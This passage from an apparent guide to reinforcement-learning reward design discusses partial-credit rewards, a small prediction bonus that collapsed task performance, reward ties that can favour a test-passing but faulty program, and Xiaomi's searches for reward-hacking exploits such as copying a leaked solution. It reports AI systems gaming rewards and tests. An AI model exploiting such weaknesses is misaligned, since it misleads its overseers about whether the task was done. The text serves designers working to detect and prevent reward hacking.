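Suppose the model meets the easy requirement 60% of the time and the hard one 2% of the time, independently, so 1.2% of its answers meet both. A rough estimate, treating each outcome as a single answer, is that partial credit initially pushes the model about 13 times as strongly towards meeting only the easy requirement as towards meeting both. If the model instead meets each requirement 11% of the time, it still meets both in about 1.2% of answers, but the push towards meeting only a particular one is just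 3.5 times as strong as the push towards meeting both.

Shang and colleagues ran this comparison with Qwen3-1.7B and requirements that can be checked automatically, such as starting the answer with a verb. They trained on 4,000 prompts using GRPO with 96 answers per prompt. When the model initially met one requirement much more often than the other, it could learn only the easier one from partial credit, but both from the all-or-nothing reward. When the initial rates were similar, both rewards tended to work well.

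With the all-or-nothing reward, however, the model learned both requirements in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest, even in the setting where this reward could beat partial credit. At a joint success rate of 1.2%, about 69% of groups of 96 answers would contain at least one that is fully correct, compared with 18% of groups of 16. There is therefore less reason to expect the all-or-nothing reward to work with smaller groups.

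A large gap between the initial rates does not always create a trap either. For some pairs of requirements with such a gap, the model learned both quickly with partial credit, sometimes when the all-or-nothing reward failed. Shang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which training that started with partial credit and later switched to a stricter reward did better than training with the stricter reward throughout, when fully correct answers were extremely rare at the start.

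A designer can at least measure how often the initial model meets each requirement and how often it meets all of them. A large imbalance between these rates is a reason to try both rewards in short runs. For essays or open-ended research, the designer may not know what the best answer looks like, and a modest sample is unlikely to include it. The designer may then mistake the most common high-scoring answer in the sample for the goal.

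### A small bonus that took over training

Adding a second reward can also mislead training, even when that reward looks too small to matter. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language model agents on tasks including ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a simulated text environment. Completing a task earned 10 points and failing earned 0. Before each action, the agent also predicted features of what it would observe next. The second reward was 0.1 times the change in its prediction score from one step to the next.

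These changes largely cancel out over an attempt, so the bonus can add or subtract at most 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success. The bonus resembles the potential-based shaping described earlier, but the guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy does not apply here because the potential depends on the policy's own predictions.

Performance collapsed in eleven runs that used this bonus throughout with GRPO's usual normalisation, across several model sizes, bonus sizes and group sizes. On ALFWorld, the agents ended up predicting almost perfectly but completing almost no tasks. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why an agent that avoids surprises would not simply stay in a dark room.

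The cause was GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If all four attempts in a group fail and receive bonuses of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, their normalised advantages are about −1.3, −0.4, +0.4 and +1.3. Because the division cancels the scale of the scores, even a tiny bonus decides the whole update when every attempt fails.

Wang's software normalised individual steps, up to about 200 in a group, instead of whole attempts. The largest possible advantage among 200 values is about 14, compared with 1.5 among four. With bonus coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest advantages were about 7 to 9, with no trend, and all three runs ended with a success rate of 1% or less. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored performance to the level of training without the bonus. That division can make an accurate but flat reward usable, but here it magnified differences that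 had little to do with the task.

Wang proposes that such a bonus is dangerous if it keeps varying within groups while its variation dominates the advantages. A single measurement at the start of training cannot establish this. One alternative bonus soon became nearly the same for every attempt and did not cause a collapse. Another, which rewarded progress in prediction, kept varying and held performance down. Wang also compared the bonus with random noise of the same variance and concluded that variation is not enough, because the policy must also be able to exploit the signal. Even when both conditions were met, training did not always collapse, and for one kind of bonus the criterion predicted harm that did not appear in the final evaluation.

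The designer can do part of this check before training. If 10% of attempts succeed, about 66% of groups of four will contain only failures. The designer can collect these all-failure groups from the initial policy, split each reward into its components, and see which component accounts for the differences between attempts. This is more informative than the variance of the total reward, which may come mostly from the few successes. But it cannot show whether the bonus will keep varying as the policy changes.

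Wang also tested a warning rule that works during training. It detected three collapses that had not been used to develop it, 13 to 73 steps in advance, with at most one false alarm among eleven healthy runs. Three collapses are too few to estimate the rule's reliability, and the results come from one researcher's preprint. In the larger models, performance on ALFWorld rose at first and then fell, so a trial that ended during the rise would have made the bonus look useful.

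### When a tiny change switches the best policy

Small changes to a reward can also have large effects when two or more actions tie for best. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that an arbitrarily small change to the reward can then switch the optimal policy from one of these actions to another. For example, if the optimal policy chooses equally among four tied actions, giving one of them the slightest advantage raises its probability from 25% to 100%. If a single action is best and stays best under small changes to the reward, the optimal policy changes continuously with the reward.

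Pass/fail rewards often create such ties, since every answer that passes scores 1. Suppose one program solves the problem and another, slightly shorter, passes only because the tests are incomplete. A length penalty that lowers the longer program's score by 0.0001 makes the faulty program uniquely optimal. The rewards with and without the penalty are almost identical by any measure of distance. Switching from the correct program to the faulty one barely changes the score under either reward, but it may greatly lower the score under the intended reward.

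Training usually stops well short of the optimal policy, and a penalty for moving away from the initial policy makes the switch less abrupt. With a penalty strength of 0.05, by the formula given earlier, a difference of 0.0001 changes the relative probability of the two programs by only 0.2%. But if every program in a group passes, GRPO's normalisation can magnify the tiny length penalty just as it magnified the prediction bonus. A designer who adds a small tie-breaker should therefore check which passing answers it favours.

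### Searching for exploits before training

The faulty answers discussed so far are ones that the initial policy already writes. Others can be so rare that no ordinary sample contains them, but an agent can search for them. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's technical report on a family of language models, describes how the company did this before reinforcement learning on coding and other tasks.

For coding tasks, the company first checked whether the tests matched the instructions. A coding agent attempted each task four times. An auditing agent then read the attempts, worked out what a correct solution required, and compared its judgement with the reward. The tests might be incomplete if a solution passed but looked wrong, or too strict if one failed but looked right. Where a reference solution existed, the company also ran the tests eight times with and without it, to exclude tasks with unstable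 results.

Four attempts are enough to find common faults but not rare ones. If 5% of attempts exploit a weakness, four attempts will miss it 81% of the time. The company therefore used another agent to look only for ways to earn the reward without doing the task, such as recovering a solution left accessible. Developers gave it examples of exploits from earlier experiments and also asked it to look for new ones.

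The agent found many exploits that the company had not seen in training and that its standard clean-up had not removed. Developers closed these gaps and ran the agent again, repeating the process as it found more. They stopped when it could no longer find a working exploit in any environment. Fixing only the faults found in the first search would have left many others in place.

Monitoring continued during training, because a changing policy may discover shortcuts that the search missed. When a grader confirmed that a coding attempt depended on a leaked answer, it set the reward for that attempt to zero. The share of confirmed reward hacking stayed below 2% throughout the training of both models, though with about 25,000 attempts per training step, 2% would be about 500 per step. The figure counts only the exploits that the monitoring detected. It also reflects the combined effect of screening,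 training examples that discouraged reward hacking, and the removal of rewards for confirmed cases, so it does not show how much the search before training contributed.

### What the search can miss

A search that finds no exploit does not rule one out, because a different agent, different instructions or a larger budget might find one. If an exploit turns up once in 1,000 attempts, a search of 100 attempts will miss it about 90% of the time. A training run that makes 16,000 attempts in environments with the same weakness will find it about sixteen times. Training also reinforces the exploits it finds. If one attempt in a group of sixteen earns the reward through an exploit and the other fifteen fail, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of about +3.9.

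The policy may also become more capable than the agent that searched for exploits. During reinforcement learning, the larger of Xiaomi's two models improved from 58.4 to 72.6 on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks. The trained policy may therefore manage an exploit that requires several steps too difficult for the searching agent. Using a stronger agent for the search, or several different ones, reduces this risk. If the searching agent comes from the same model family as the policy's grader, both may miss the same faults.

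Someone must also be able to recognise an exploit. This is fairly easy when an agent has copied a solution instead of writing one, but much harder when a reward model gives a high score to a persuasive essay with a weak argument. The search can produce high-scoring essays, but a person or another source of judgement closer to the intended reward must decide which of them are bad.

A deliberate search can also find exploits that training would never reach. An agent told to look for shortcuts behaves differently from a policy attempting the task, and reward errors on answers the policy almost never writes have little effect in a short run. The number of exploits found therefore poorly predicts how much reward hacking will occur. Removing an exploit is still worthwhile when the fix leaves the task unchanged, as deleting a leaked solution does. Lowering the score of a mediocre answer is riskier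 because it can remove the only signal the model has to learn from.
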